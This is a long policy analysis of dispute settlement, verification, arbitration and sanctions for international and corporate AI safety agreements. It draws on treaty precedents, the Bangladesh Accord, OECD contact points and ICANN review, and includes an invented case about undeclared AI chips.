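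The draft borrows its questions, deadlines and remedies from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but cuts the time for a reply from ten days to five. The paper says that even five days may be too long. The draft also borrows the convention's challenge inspection, but requires the consent of every Council member, whereas the convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The text does not exclude the accused country from that decision, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of itself or a finding against itself.

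This makes the procedure much stronger against third countries than against the United States and China, the two that matter most. If both suspected a data centre in another member's territory, that member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

The draft also stops setting deadlines after the fifth day, just when a dispute becomes serious. It doesn't limit how long the Council can take to decide on an inspection or reach a finding. The process is intended to be fast enough for members to wait for a ruling before they take protective action, but a government that sees no end date has less reason to wait.

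### What a milder agreement could keep

If governments agreed only to notify one another of very large training runs, test models before release and report incidents, they could keep the first four steps almost unchanged. A deadline for answering, a copy to a neutral office and a closed session of engineers would be as useful in a dispute about a late incident report as in one about superintelligence. Extra monitoring would also be a suitable remedy, because it restores confidence without requiring anyone to admit guilt.

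Confiscating hardware and authorising military strikes make sense only if members believe that one violation could kill everyone. In a milder agreement, such threats would make governments less willing to answer questions honestly. Members would also have to drop the presumption about intent, since large training runs would be legal, and the limit of 16 chips, which is designed for a near-total halt and would be very hard to enforce. Baker and colleagues limit their study of verification to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which is closer to what members of a milder agreement would need to monitor.

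Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route to the halt they propose. In its early stages, the United States and China would give each other advance notice of major training runs and confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centres. These stages include secure communication channels but no dispute procedure. Adding the right to ask a question at that point would be sensible, because governments could practise on small discrepancies before they faced a serious accusation.

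### How to establish the facts

Baker and colleagues wrote their study as a working paper for RAND, an American research institute, and it had not been peer reviewed. They divide verification into four questions. Did the declared training happen as described? Did it follow the rules? Were the declared chips also used for anything else? Does the country have undeclared chips? A country that wants to cheat will look for the question that is checked least well, so perfect monitoring of known data centres is not much help if it is easy to hide another one.

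*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips more than searching for secret data centres. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but only a few companies make the chips. Once inspectors know how many chips a country has and how long they ran, they can subtract the computing time used for declared work and see whether enough is left for a violation. The difficult part is confirming that the declared work took place.

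The table combines the judgements of these two reports with those of the draft's authors.

| Method | What it can show | Ready? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip registers | What a member says it owns and runs | Yes | A cheat leaves things out |
| Sales and supply records | How many chips a country has bought | Yes | Smuggling and resale |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Yes, from about 10,000 chips | Sites underground, under water or inside factories |
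| Physical inspections | How many chips a site has, and how they are connected | Yes | Needs access; says little about past use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that involves many people | Yes | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| National intelligence | Almost any violation | Yes | Hard to show to others |
| Network taps and power sensors next to the chips | Whether activity matches the declared work | Needs research | Countries may have to make and install millions |
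| Rerunning samples of the declared work | Whether the declared training happened | Needs research | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust |
| Security features inside the chips | Where chips are and exactly what they ran | Needs years of research | The other side may not trust the manufacturer |

Power data work well for large sites because one H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, and ten thousand use seven megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre, since both need heavy power lines. Smuggling leaves a bigger gap in sales records. They estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by 2025.

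Large projects are hard to keep secret because they involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini names 1,254. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but can't say how well they would work. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report anything. The draft tries to make reporting safer by cancelling confidentiality agreements that would prevent it and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

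Security features inside chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, but their record is poor. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security features. Fixing a flaw in the hardware may mean replacing the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about secure devices attached to existing chips. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, but expected most other methods to take years of research. Both reports predate the break-ins of 2026, so some of these estimates may be out of date.

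Scher and Thiergart also argue that access can often replace missing technology. If governments let inspectors into data centres, a shortage of sensors matters less. This holds for counting chips, but less so for finding out what the chips were doing last month, which is what the accuser will usually want to know.

### A worked case: the missing chips

The following invented case applies Article XI's deadlines to a milder agreement with three rules. Every 90 days, members must register all groups of more than 1,000 AI chips that they hold. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without outside tests. Members other than the accuser and the accused can vote to order a challenge inspection.

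State B's register of 10 January lists 200,000 chips, all comparable to an H100. By the end of February, State A has added up manufacturers' sales records and found that B's companies bought 220,000. The 20,000 chips missing from the register would have cost roughly $600 million, too much to be a clerical error.

| Date | If B is innocent | If B is in breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A asks B about the gap and attaches the sales records | The same |
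| 2 March | B acknowledges the question | The same |
| 6 March | B says that 14,000 chips arrived after 10 January and are in a warehouse, and that 6,000 failed and went back to the manufacturer. It lists the serial numbers | B says that 40 universities have 500 chips each, below the registration limit. It withholds the serial numbers, citing privacy |
| 9 March | In a closed session, the manufacturer's records match the 6,000 returns | Seven of the ten universities that the technical body contacts have never received such chips. Satellite images suggest that a closed aluminium smelter is using about 20 megawatts |
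| 10 March | B invites inspectors to the warehouse | A requests a challenge inspection of the smelter |
| 12 March | Inspectors find the chips, and A closes the question | The uninvolved members approve the inspection |
| 13 March | | Inspectors find 20,000 connected chips and have them switched off |
| 27 March | | The technical body reports on what the chips were doing |
| 30 March | | The Council finds a breach and orders registration and permanent monitoring |

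If B is innocent, the dispute takes 11 days and nobody outside a small group needs to know about it. The inspectors don't have to check every chip. If 1,000 of the 14,000 were missing, a random check of 60 serial numbers would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip. B's answer was easy to test because it named a place, a manufacturer and individual chips.

B would have done worse under the draft agreement. The draft requires 14 days' notice before a member moves AI chips, and it treats broken chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. B's late paperwork would therefore have been at least one violation. A strict register helps detect more cheating, but it also leads to more accusations against governments that are merely disorganised.

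In the other version, B gives a specific but false answer, which takes three days to disprove and becomes new evidence against B. A vague reply might have kept A guessing for weeks. The inspectors prove the first breach as soon as they count the chips, because B should have registered them. B now says that the site runs weather simulations. Checking this takes two more weeks of reading logs, interviewing staff and comparing the claimed work with the electricity used.

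With the methods that are ready today, the technical body might not be able to establish much more than that. It could perhaps report that the simulations would have needed only a fifth of the electricity, but not what used the rest. The Council would then be sure that there was an undeclared data centre, but would only suspect a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly burdensome responses to findings like this: requesting clarification, investigating one point closely, applying a more intrusive check in one place, pausing a group of chips and imposing a partial penalty. In this case, permanent monitoring is a reasonable response to what the Council can prove.

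If B is the United States or China and the draft's own voting rule applies, the procedure would stop on 12 March, when B refuses its consent. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or presume that it hides a more serious one. Either rule would at least stop B from claiming that the failed inspection had cleared it, but B would still have a vote on what happened next and could give notice to leave.

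### Compared with a training run

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 20,000 H100s would need about 58 days for 10²⁶ operations. If B began training on the day A sent its question, the run would be about 21% complete when the inspectors entered and half complete when the Council ruled. Switching the chips off when the inspectors arrive, before anyone has proved what they were being used for, is therefore more useful than a fast ruling. The draft allows the technical body to order this wherever it can't verify how chips are being used.

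B would more likely begin training as soon as it had the chips. If it began on 2 January, it would finish on 1 March, just as A's question arrived. No dispute procedure can make up for a question that comes so late. The register is updated only every 90 days, which is longer than the training run. Monthly updates could bring the question forward by up to two months, while halving B's reply time would save two and a half days.

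The same chips would reach the draft's own limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours, before B even had to acknowledge the question. The draft therefore requires American and Chinese inspectors, already on site, to approve in writing any run above 10²² operations. Article XI would be useful mostly for finding hidden chips, since it could hardly ever catch a forbidden run in progress.

Delay also matters if the run never finishes. The breach case takes 29 days from question to ruling, about as long as the delay that shortened the joint pause in Gan's model by four months.

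### Would friends judge fairly?

Even if the accused government cannot vote, its allies can, and they might refuse an inspection that they would approve for any other country. A government that expects this has little reason to present its evidence. Chemical weapons disputes became much harder to settle once governments split along alliance lines over Syria.

Holding fewer votes would partly solve this problem. In the invented case, B's account had already proved untenable on 9 March, before anyone voted. The technical body could automatically run the same kind of check for every complaint and send its findings to all members. The draft partly provides for this by requiring the body to give everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. That lets the two governments reach their own conclusions but leaves other members dependent on what they are told.

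Governments could also be entitled to a fixed number of inspections without a vote. The draft already limits harassment by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so the vote adds little protection for innocent countries. The INF Treaty gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for its first three years, and the other side could not veto them. A similar quota for AI data centres would remove allies from the most important decision, which is whether to inspect.

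But no voting rule can make the final judgement impartial. Governments will still decide for political reasons whether a hidden data centre is a serious breach or an oversight. Calling it an oversight will be harder if everyone has the same photographs and chip count.

### What inspectors might learn

A developer's most valuable secrets are its model's weights and training methods, and a thief could carry the weights out on a few storage drives. Governments also use AI chips for intelligence and military work. An accuser might invent a suspicion to see inside a rival's laboratory.

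Inspectors can count chips without seeing any of this. They need serial numbers, the cable layout and perhaps the electricity meter readings. Under the draft, the accuser and the accused both approve the inspection team from lists drawn up in advance, and inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. The draft also allows lighter checks at sensitive sites. Data centre locations are also secret, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

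The risk is far greater when inspectors want to know what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues describe a possible solution, a small computing centre that both sides guard. The accuser supplies and secures the computers, so it can trust the result. The accused controls everything that leaves the building, so it can ensure that only the result gets out, which might be just a pass or a fail. Scher and Thiergart, however, call a computing centre that rivals both trust "a tall order". Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a related technique with Anthropic, using chips that let two parties run an agreed test without showing each other their data. This technique may not be secure against a determined government.

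The objection is therefore a weak argument against inspecting the smelter, but a strong one against fully reconstructing what happened there. A government negotiating an agreement now could accept inspections, refuse full reconstructions, and base its rules on chips that inspectors can count. Inspectors would then find undeclared data centres but might miss a forbidden run in a declared one.

### Can it keep up?

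Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a year after the invented case, B could train an equally capable model on the same 20,000 chips in about 20 days. The 29-day procedure that interrupted the original run would end more than a week after the new one finished.

The draft deals with this by banning research that makes training more efficient. A milder agreement would allow such research, so its members would have to lower their limits regularly and register smaller groups of chips, which are harder to find. Baker and colleagues don't expect verification to hold back a fixed level of ability for ever. They think it could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before everyone has those models.

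A late finding also leaves the accused with any model it has already trained. The remedies listed in Article XI cover hardware and future activity but not deleting a finished model. Even if the Council ordered B to delete one, inspectors couldn't be sure that nobody had kept a copy. They could only keep watching B's large data centres for signs that someone was running it.

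## Disputes that involve companies and other non-state parties

Only a government can start a dispute under the draft's Article XI. But companies own most of the models and logs, and they are often at fault. A treaty binds them only through the laws their governments pass. A government is responsible under international law for a private company's conduct only in limited cases, such as when the government directed the conduct or failed to take reasonable care to prevent harm to another state.

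Governments have sometimes agreed to arbitrate over harm caused by private companies. Canada did so after fumes from a private smelter damaged farms in Washington State, and in 1938 a tribunal awarded the United States $78,000. That case went ahead because Canada consented, but many disputes about AI would have no obvious forum.

| Dispute | Where it could go today | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign developer's agent enters a government's computers, as in the Medicare case | A national court, or a protest to the developer's government | The damage may be too small for a lawsuit, and the other government can refuse arbitration |
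| An auditor finds that a developer's controls don't work, and the developer disagrees | Whatever their contract provides | The developer can hire a different auditor |
| Researchers think a developer has broken a safety pledge | The press or a consumer-protection agency | They have no contract with the developer, and the agency can ignore them |
| A standards body rejects a small developer's model | A lawsuit under competition law | It may take years, and the developer can't wait that long |

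A statute doesn't necessarily let researchers sue. Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for not following its own safety framework.

### A contract between brands and unions

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. *Legal sanction, international organisations and the Bangladesh Accord* (Croucher, Houssart and colleagues, 2018) reports that auditors acting for a North American brand had inspected the building in 2011 and 2012. Within weeks of the collapse, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with more than 30 clothing brands. Over 200 brands eventually joined.

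The Bangladesh Accord was a five-year contract. Brands promised to let independent engineers inspect their suppliers' factories and to make the suppliers fix hazards by set deadlines. They also had to pay prices that made the repairs affordable and stop buying from suppliers that refused. A dispute went through three steps:

1. A union or brand complained to a steering committee of three union and three brand representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote.
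2. Either side could appeal to arbitrators, whose award was final.
3. The winner could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award, under a 1958 treaty, the New York Convention, that covers most of the world.

The unions brought two cases to arbitration, in July and October 2016, after the committee split three to three on both complaints. They alleged that each brand had let its suppliers miss repair deadlines and had not made the repairs affordable. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), the brands argued that a deadlocked committee had decided nothing, so the unions had nothing to appeal. The tribunal rejected this argument in September 2017, nearly 14 months after the first claim. Had it agreed, brand representatives could have kept any case from reaching arbitration by voting together.

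The arbitration clause was badly drafted. It did not say where the arbitration would take place or who would administer it, and it cited a UN model for national statutes instead of a set of rules for running a case. In *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2013), a law professor had pointed out other flaws and guessed that the parties would "muddle through". They did, because both brands agreed to use the UN's standard arbitration rules for these disputes only. The 2018 version of the agreement named the rules, the administrator and the place, and added the option of mediation.

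Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018, the first about 17 months after the unions filed and the second about 15 months after, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The unions' lawyers at Covington (2018) noted that the second brand settled eight days after the unions submitted their reply on the merits. It agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 per factory, and $300,000 to a union fund.

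IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports that none of this brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs when the unions filed their case. A year later, one supplier had gone from about 50% complete to more than 90%, while many others were still near 50%. This is the winning side's account, and no tribunal ever ruled on whether the brands had broken their promises. The tribunal published the outlines of the cases but kept the brands' names secret, and the public still doesn't know them. The secrecy may have made it easier to settle, but it spared the brands much of the embarrassment.

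Brands signed mainly because customers, unions and campaigners put pressure on them after the disaster. A manager at H&M, the biggest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, said that the binding nature of the text "was not a big issue", according to FDRA's *Legal Experts Debate U.S. Retailers’ Risks of Signing Bangladesh Accord*. Gap refused to join because of the arbitration clause. If a company ignored an arbitration order, Gap wanted expulsion to be the only remedy in most cases. Four law professors replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Wal-Mart, Gap skirt the issue* (2013) that this would release a company from its obligations. They added that Gap and Walmart routinely signed binding arbitration clauses in other contracts, including those with the factories that made their clothes.

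Croucher and colleagues attribute the improvement in safety mostly to published inspections and the threat of legal action. They warn that clothing companies are unusually sensitive to consumer opinion, and that a brand could escape by moving its orders to another country. Despite the binding clause, 300 brands had signed the successor agreement by September 2026, the most so far, according to the International Accord (2026). Companies can still refuse, and IndustriALL (2026) complained that four brands, including Hugo Boss, did not intend to sign the renewed agreement for Pakistan.

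### Complaints through a government office

The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies cover human rights, consumer protection, the environment and other areas. They are recommendations, but each of the 52 governments that have adopted them must run a national contact point. This office handles complaints about companies operating in or from its country. Anyone with an interest in the matter can complain. The contact point decides whether to accept the case, offers to mediate, publishes a final statement and may check later what the company has done. If several countries are involved, their contact points first agree on which one will lead.

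The company doesn't have to consent to the complaint, but it can refuse to take part. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) gives the results for 2025:

| | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | 120, more than twice the previous record |
| Cases closed | 56 |
| Rejected at the first assessment | 26 |
| Accepted and concluded | 30 |
| Ended in agreement | 7, or 23% of those accepted |
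| Average time to conclude a case | 29 months, against a target of 12 to 14 |

When the parties reached no agreement, the most common reason was that the company declined mediation, which happened in 39% of those cases. In seven cases, contact points ruled on whether the company had followed the guidelines, and they ruled against the company every time. They had planned to follow up 16 of the cases concluded in 2024 but reported only six follow-ups in 2025. Of the companies in those six cases, two had carried out all the recommendations and two had carried out none.

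A complaint against Uber is perhaps the closest to a dispute about AI. An alliance of drivers complained to the Dutch contact point in April 2021, partly about software that could cut drivers off from work. The two sides never agreed on terms for mediation. In May 2025, four years after the complaint, the contact point found that Uber had fallen short on pay, on how it deactivated drivers and on consulting them.

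OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, says in its *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) that some complaints have changed how companies behave but that performance varies between countries. It mainly criticises the standards for being voluntary, and it wants governments to replace them with binding law. Companies that ignore a contact point's recommendations face few consequences beyond bad publicity. Canada has tried to add another. In 2015 it told a mining company that having ignored a complaint would count against it if it asked for government help abroad.

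The contact points are still the easiest of these procedures to use for AI, because they already exist. The OECD adopted guidance on responsible AI in 2026. The United States, Britain and France all have contact points. China does not, but French members of parliament have filed a complaint with France's against Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean retailer that sells in France, so someone could probably file a similar complaint about a Chinese AI developer. The procedure can also apply to private standards bodies. Britain's contact point found in 2022 that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar, had readmitted a member without properly checking its human-rights record.

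### Domain names

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinates the internet's address system. It has one procedure for disputes between other parties and another for complaints about itself.

Since 1999, anyone who registers a name ending in .com or most other general endings has had to accept the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy as part of the registration contract. A trademark owner who wants the name must prove that it is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith. The registrant has 20 days to reply, and a panel normally decides within two weeks of being appointed. The only remedies are to cancel the name or transfer it. The company through which the name was registered carries out the decision after ten business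 days unless the registrant goes to court.

This procedure is fast and heavily used. The World Intellectual Property Organization alone receives about 6,000 cases a year, and most take around two months. Registrants consent to the procedure because they can't get a domain name otherwise, and the panel's decision can take effect without their cooperation because they don't control the register. Critics say the design is biased because the trademark owner chooses which organisation hears the case. Owners win about 95% of decisions, though many registrants never reply.

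ICANN's Independent Review Process is closer to what a standards body for AI might need. Under the bylaws that ICANN (2016) adopted, any person, group or company materially harmed by an ICANN decision can ask a panel, normally of three members, whether ICANN broke its own rules. The bylaws call the result binding and enforceable in court. ICANN pays for the panel, which makes it more affordable for small claimants to bring a case. ICANN accepted these terms when the US government was preparing to give up its oversight of the address system, and many who depended on the system wanted another check on ICANN first.

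The dispute over the .web domain ending shows what can happen after a complainant wins. In July 2016 a small company secretly backed by Verisign, which runs .com, won the rights to .web at auction for $135 million. The runner-up, Afilias, demanded a review. In May 2021 the review panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws by failing to decide whether Verisign's arrangement with the company was allowed, and named Afilias the prevailing party, as ICANN's *Consideration of Final Declaration in the Afilias Domains No. 3 Limited* (2022) acknowledges. But the panel refused to cancel the auction or award .web to Afilias, and Domain Name Wire (2026) says that Afilias lost.

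The panel also recommended that ICANN pause the handover of .web, but ICANN (2022) described this recommendation as non-binding. In April 2023 ICANN's board considered the arrangement and again sided with the auction's winner. The runner-up, now called Altanovo (2023), asked for a second review but has apparently since dropped the case, and Domain Incite suspects that Verisign paid it to do so. A review panel that can only find a breach leaves the decision to the body that committed it, and ten years after the auction no panel had decided who should run .web.

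### What would make a developer sign

By early December 2026, no published AI pledge or accord contained an arbitration clause that outsiders could use. The White House Accord is legally voluntary, and SAFA had announced no enforcement powers. OpenAI and Anthropic's planned contract for testing each other's models will probably include a way to settle disputes, as commercial contracts usually do, but only those two companies could use it. The full text of the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement isn't public.

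Developers would need a reason to go further. Individual users may not care enough to create the kind of pressure that clothing brands faced. Governments, large banks and hospitals that buy AI could make the clause a condition of their contracts. Cloud companies could require it of developers that rent their computers, as registrars require people to accept the domain-name policy. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which own the biggest clouds, also develop or invest in frontier models.

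### A clause for a safety pledge

The clause below is a sketch. A real one would need proper definitions, and the parties would have to negotiate the numbers.

> The developer promises every other signatory that it will follow its published safety framework for three years, and it may weaken the framework only after giving six months' public notice. Governments, large customers, approved evaluators and one association of independent researchers may sign. Any signatory may complain of a breach without proving that it suffered damage. The developer may use the same procedure to contest an evaluator's finding, which stands until the tribunal rules. The accused party replies within ten days. After 21 days either side may go to arbitration, whether or not anyone else has reached a decision. Three arbitrators, one of them a technical expert, sit in The Hague under the UN's standard arbitration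 rules and rule within 90 days. The Permanent Court of Arbitration administers the case, and the developer pays the tribunal's fees. In urgent cases, an emergency arbitrator may within five days order the developer to withhold or restrict a model until the tribunal rules. The developer shows secret material only to an independent expert, who reports the relevant facts to both sides. The parties' names and the result are public. The tribunal may order the developer to run a promised test, restrict a model or pay for an outside evaluation, and may set a sum for each day that the developer disobeys.

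The developer makes its promises to outsiders because promising rivals to withhold a model could break competition law. In many countries, the contract would be enforceable only if the signatories gave something in return, such as business from customers or work from evaluators.

Researchers who notice a skipped safety test have usually lost nothing themselves, so a requirement to prove damage would exclude them. Letting only one association sign for them is a compromise. The association could filter out weak complaints, but it might also become too friendly with the developer. The wording of the third paragraph prevents a repeat of the argument about the deadlocked committee, which lasted longer than this entire procedure should.

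Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before publishing its safety documentation. Even a 90-day ruling would have come after the documentation, whereas an emergency arbitrator could have acted within days. But the arbitrator would first have had to decide whether the pledge covered an "experimental" release, so a precise pledge matters at least as much as a fast procedure.

If an expert reviews evidence that the complainant can't see, the complainant may lose because of evidence it had no chance to question. Courts and arbitrators already use similar arrangements for trade secrets. Confidential expert review would probably work for a question like whether a developer ran a test, and less well for whether its safeguards were adequate.

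The strongest objection is that companies would make weaker pledges if those pledges were enforceable. A company's lawyers would remove anything from the framework that they couldn't guarantee. Some of this would be healthy, since it would reveal which promises the company never expected to keep. Buyers could limit this weakening by insisting on a minimum, such as outside testing before release. The clause also would not have stopped Anthropic in February 2026 from dropping its promise to pause, but it would have forced the company to announce the change six months earlier.

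### When the developer is the claimant

AI developers may already have access to a kind of arbitration that people harmed by their models lack. More than 2,000 investment treaties let foreign companies claim compensation from governments, often without going to local courts first. The company typically argues that the government took its property or treated it unfairly. Arbitrators usually award money rather than repeal the rule that led to the claim, but the threat of a large award may discourage governments from adopting such rules.

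The tobacco company Philip Morris used such treaties to challenge rules on cigarette packaging in Uruguay and Australia. It lost both cases, but the Uruguayan case took six years, and Australia recovered only part of its legal costs. After Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations early, the Swedish energy company Vattenfall brought a treaty claim, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay it about €1.4 billion. The treaty claim was only part of the reason for the payment, because Germany's constitutional court had also found that some compensation was due.

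A rule requiring every developer to test its models would be fairly safe from such claims. An order to close a data centre or delete a finished model looks more like the German case. A state may face a claim even if it acts on security grounds, as Sweden did in 2022 when Huawei brought one over a ban on its equipment in new mobile networks.

Investment claims threaten AI rules in some countries more than others, because they depend on which treaties are in force. The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other, and the American trade agreement with Australia doesn't let investors bring claims against governments. An American developer could still try to claim through a subsidiary in a country with a suitable treaty. Philip Morris tried this against Australia and failed because it had reorganised its business when the dispute was already foreseeable. A developer that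 reorganised earlier might succeed.

An AI agreement could let its members block investors' claims against safety rules they adopt to carry it out. A Pacific trade agreement that took effect in 2018 lets its members do this for tobacco controls. Each member of the AI agreement would also have to make sure that its older investment treaties did not still allow such claims.

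## What follows a breach: sanctions and withdrawal

Once members of an AI agreement have established that a government broke it, or let its developers break it, they can punish the government, help it comply or let the matter drop. The government can also leave the agreement.

### Six responses

The table below lists responses to a breach from mildest to most severe. The last column covers the United States and China because they host the leading developers.

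| Response | Who can apply it | Cost to the sender | Against the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone with evidence | Perhaps an intelligence source | Hurts companies with foreign customers more than governments |
| Loss of votes or technical help | The treaty's members | Little money, some contact with the offender | Weak: neither needs the help |
| Extra monitoring | The treaty's inspectors | Staff, and perhaps equal access to its own sites | Useful, but only with consent |
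| Loss of market or chip access | Governments with big markets or chip suppliers | Lost sales or lost AI services | Slows China; could hurt American companies |
| Matching suspension | Any party that was also holding back | The safety that restraint had bought | Strong between these two, but may end the agreement |
| Economic sanctions | Governments, or the UN Security Council | Trade, higher prices and retaliation | Limited: both can retaliate, and both have a UN veto |

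Publicity may be the main penalty for a great power that breaches an agreement. In the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that no country can switch off another's training runs, and expects great powers to comply mostly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters more to a country that still gains from trading with others, and Finke is not sure that a country with very advanced AI would still gain from it.

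Taking away voting rights or technical aid has a poor record against determined governments. In 2007 the IAEA cut nearly half of its aid projects in Iran, but Iran kept enriching uranium. In 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights over its gas attacks. Syria began to cooperate properly only after its government fell in December 2024.

Chip controls are more painful, but for both sides. Brookings notes that in 2025 the United States required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later reversed the decision. Because of the rule, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the first quarter affected, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The United States also can't threaten to withhold chips that it already withholds, but it could offer to loosen the controls if China complied. The controls may therefore be more useful for rewarding compliance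 than for punishing a breach.

A party can respond to a breach by suspending only some of its own obligations. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, alleging that the United States had broken it. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and then stopped sending most of its own data and notifications. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads until the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement could allow a similar first step, in which the wronged party withholds reports but doesn't resume training. But both sides would then know less about each other just when they are most suspicious.

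Full economic sanctions are the least credible threat the United States and China can make against each other. In April 2025 they raised tariffs on each other above 100% and China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, but both countries backed down within weeks.

### Sanctions that return without a vote

The UN has tried a way around the veto. When the Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it agreed to lift its sanctions but included a "snapback" clause. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

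Britain, France and Germany notified the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was breaching the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran had long been exceeding the deal's limits on uranium enrichment. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

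Iran, Russia and China say the notice was invalid because the three European governments had broken the deal first, by not delivering the promised economic benefits after the United States left in 2018, and had not completed the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans reply that they started that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were clear. Iran, Russia and China also say that the Council's resolution expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it. A similar question arose in 2020, when the United States tried to use the clause two years after leaving the deal and 13 of the Council's members objected.

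The clause worked as its drafters intended, and no government friendly to Iran could block it. The EU and Britain restored their own sanctions, but Russia and China refused to recognise the UN's. An AI agreement could use a similar clause to bring back restrictions on chip sales to a third country. It would have to specify who may give notice, whether a member that is itself in breach may do so, and which steps must come first. Even then, the restrictions would have little effect if either the United States or China kept selling the chips.

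### Market access in return for safety tests

Countries without frontier developers can still threaten to stop buying from them. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's proposal that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members let a company sell in their combined markets only if it accepts testing before release and independent audits. This would give testers a power that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

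Anthropic's revenue illustrates how much pressure such a coalition might exert. It was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). About a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, as the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reported from its share prospectus. If that share still holds and coalition members account for, at a guess, 60% of it, they would provide a fifth of Anthropic's sales, or $3.4 billion a quarter.

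Suppose also that tests and audits cost $50 million a quarter, and that Anthropic loses 10% of its sales in the coalition, or $340 million, while it waits for the results. Complying would cost $390 million and refusing $3.4 billion, so Anthropic should comply. But if the coalition demanded that a model that fails the tests stay off the market everywhere, and holding back its best model cost Anthropic 25% of its worldwide sales, or $4.25 billion, it would do better to give up the coalition's market. On these numbers, the coalition could insist on tests but probably not on a long pause.

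Rapid growth also weakens the threat. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, an average of about $8.1 billion a quarter. Without the coalition's customers, Anthropic would still have had $13.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter, two-thirds more than that average.

A ban would also have drawbacks for the coalition. If only Anthropic refused the tests, customers could switch to OpenAI or Google. If Washington told every American developer to refuse, customers would have to use weaker models or Chinese ones. This concern is realistic because the Trump administration had asked developers not to give Britain's institute their unreleased models, then reversed itself in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph.

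Washington can also cut off the supply. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the US export ban of June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so everyone lost access to the two models for 18 days. Uppsala University (2026) warns that Europe's strongest cyber capability comes from a private company, under a licence that a foreign government can revoke. A coalition that closed its market might therefore weaken its own defences against the agents it was worried about.

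The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem. It banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, but members could still buy them from one another. Members of an AI coalition without a frontier developer could not buy frontier models from one another. The coalition would also have trouble keeping out Chinese open-weight models. It could bar banks and hospitals from using untested ones, but it would hardly stop hobbyists from downloading them.

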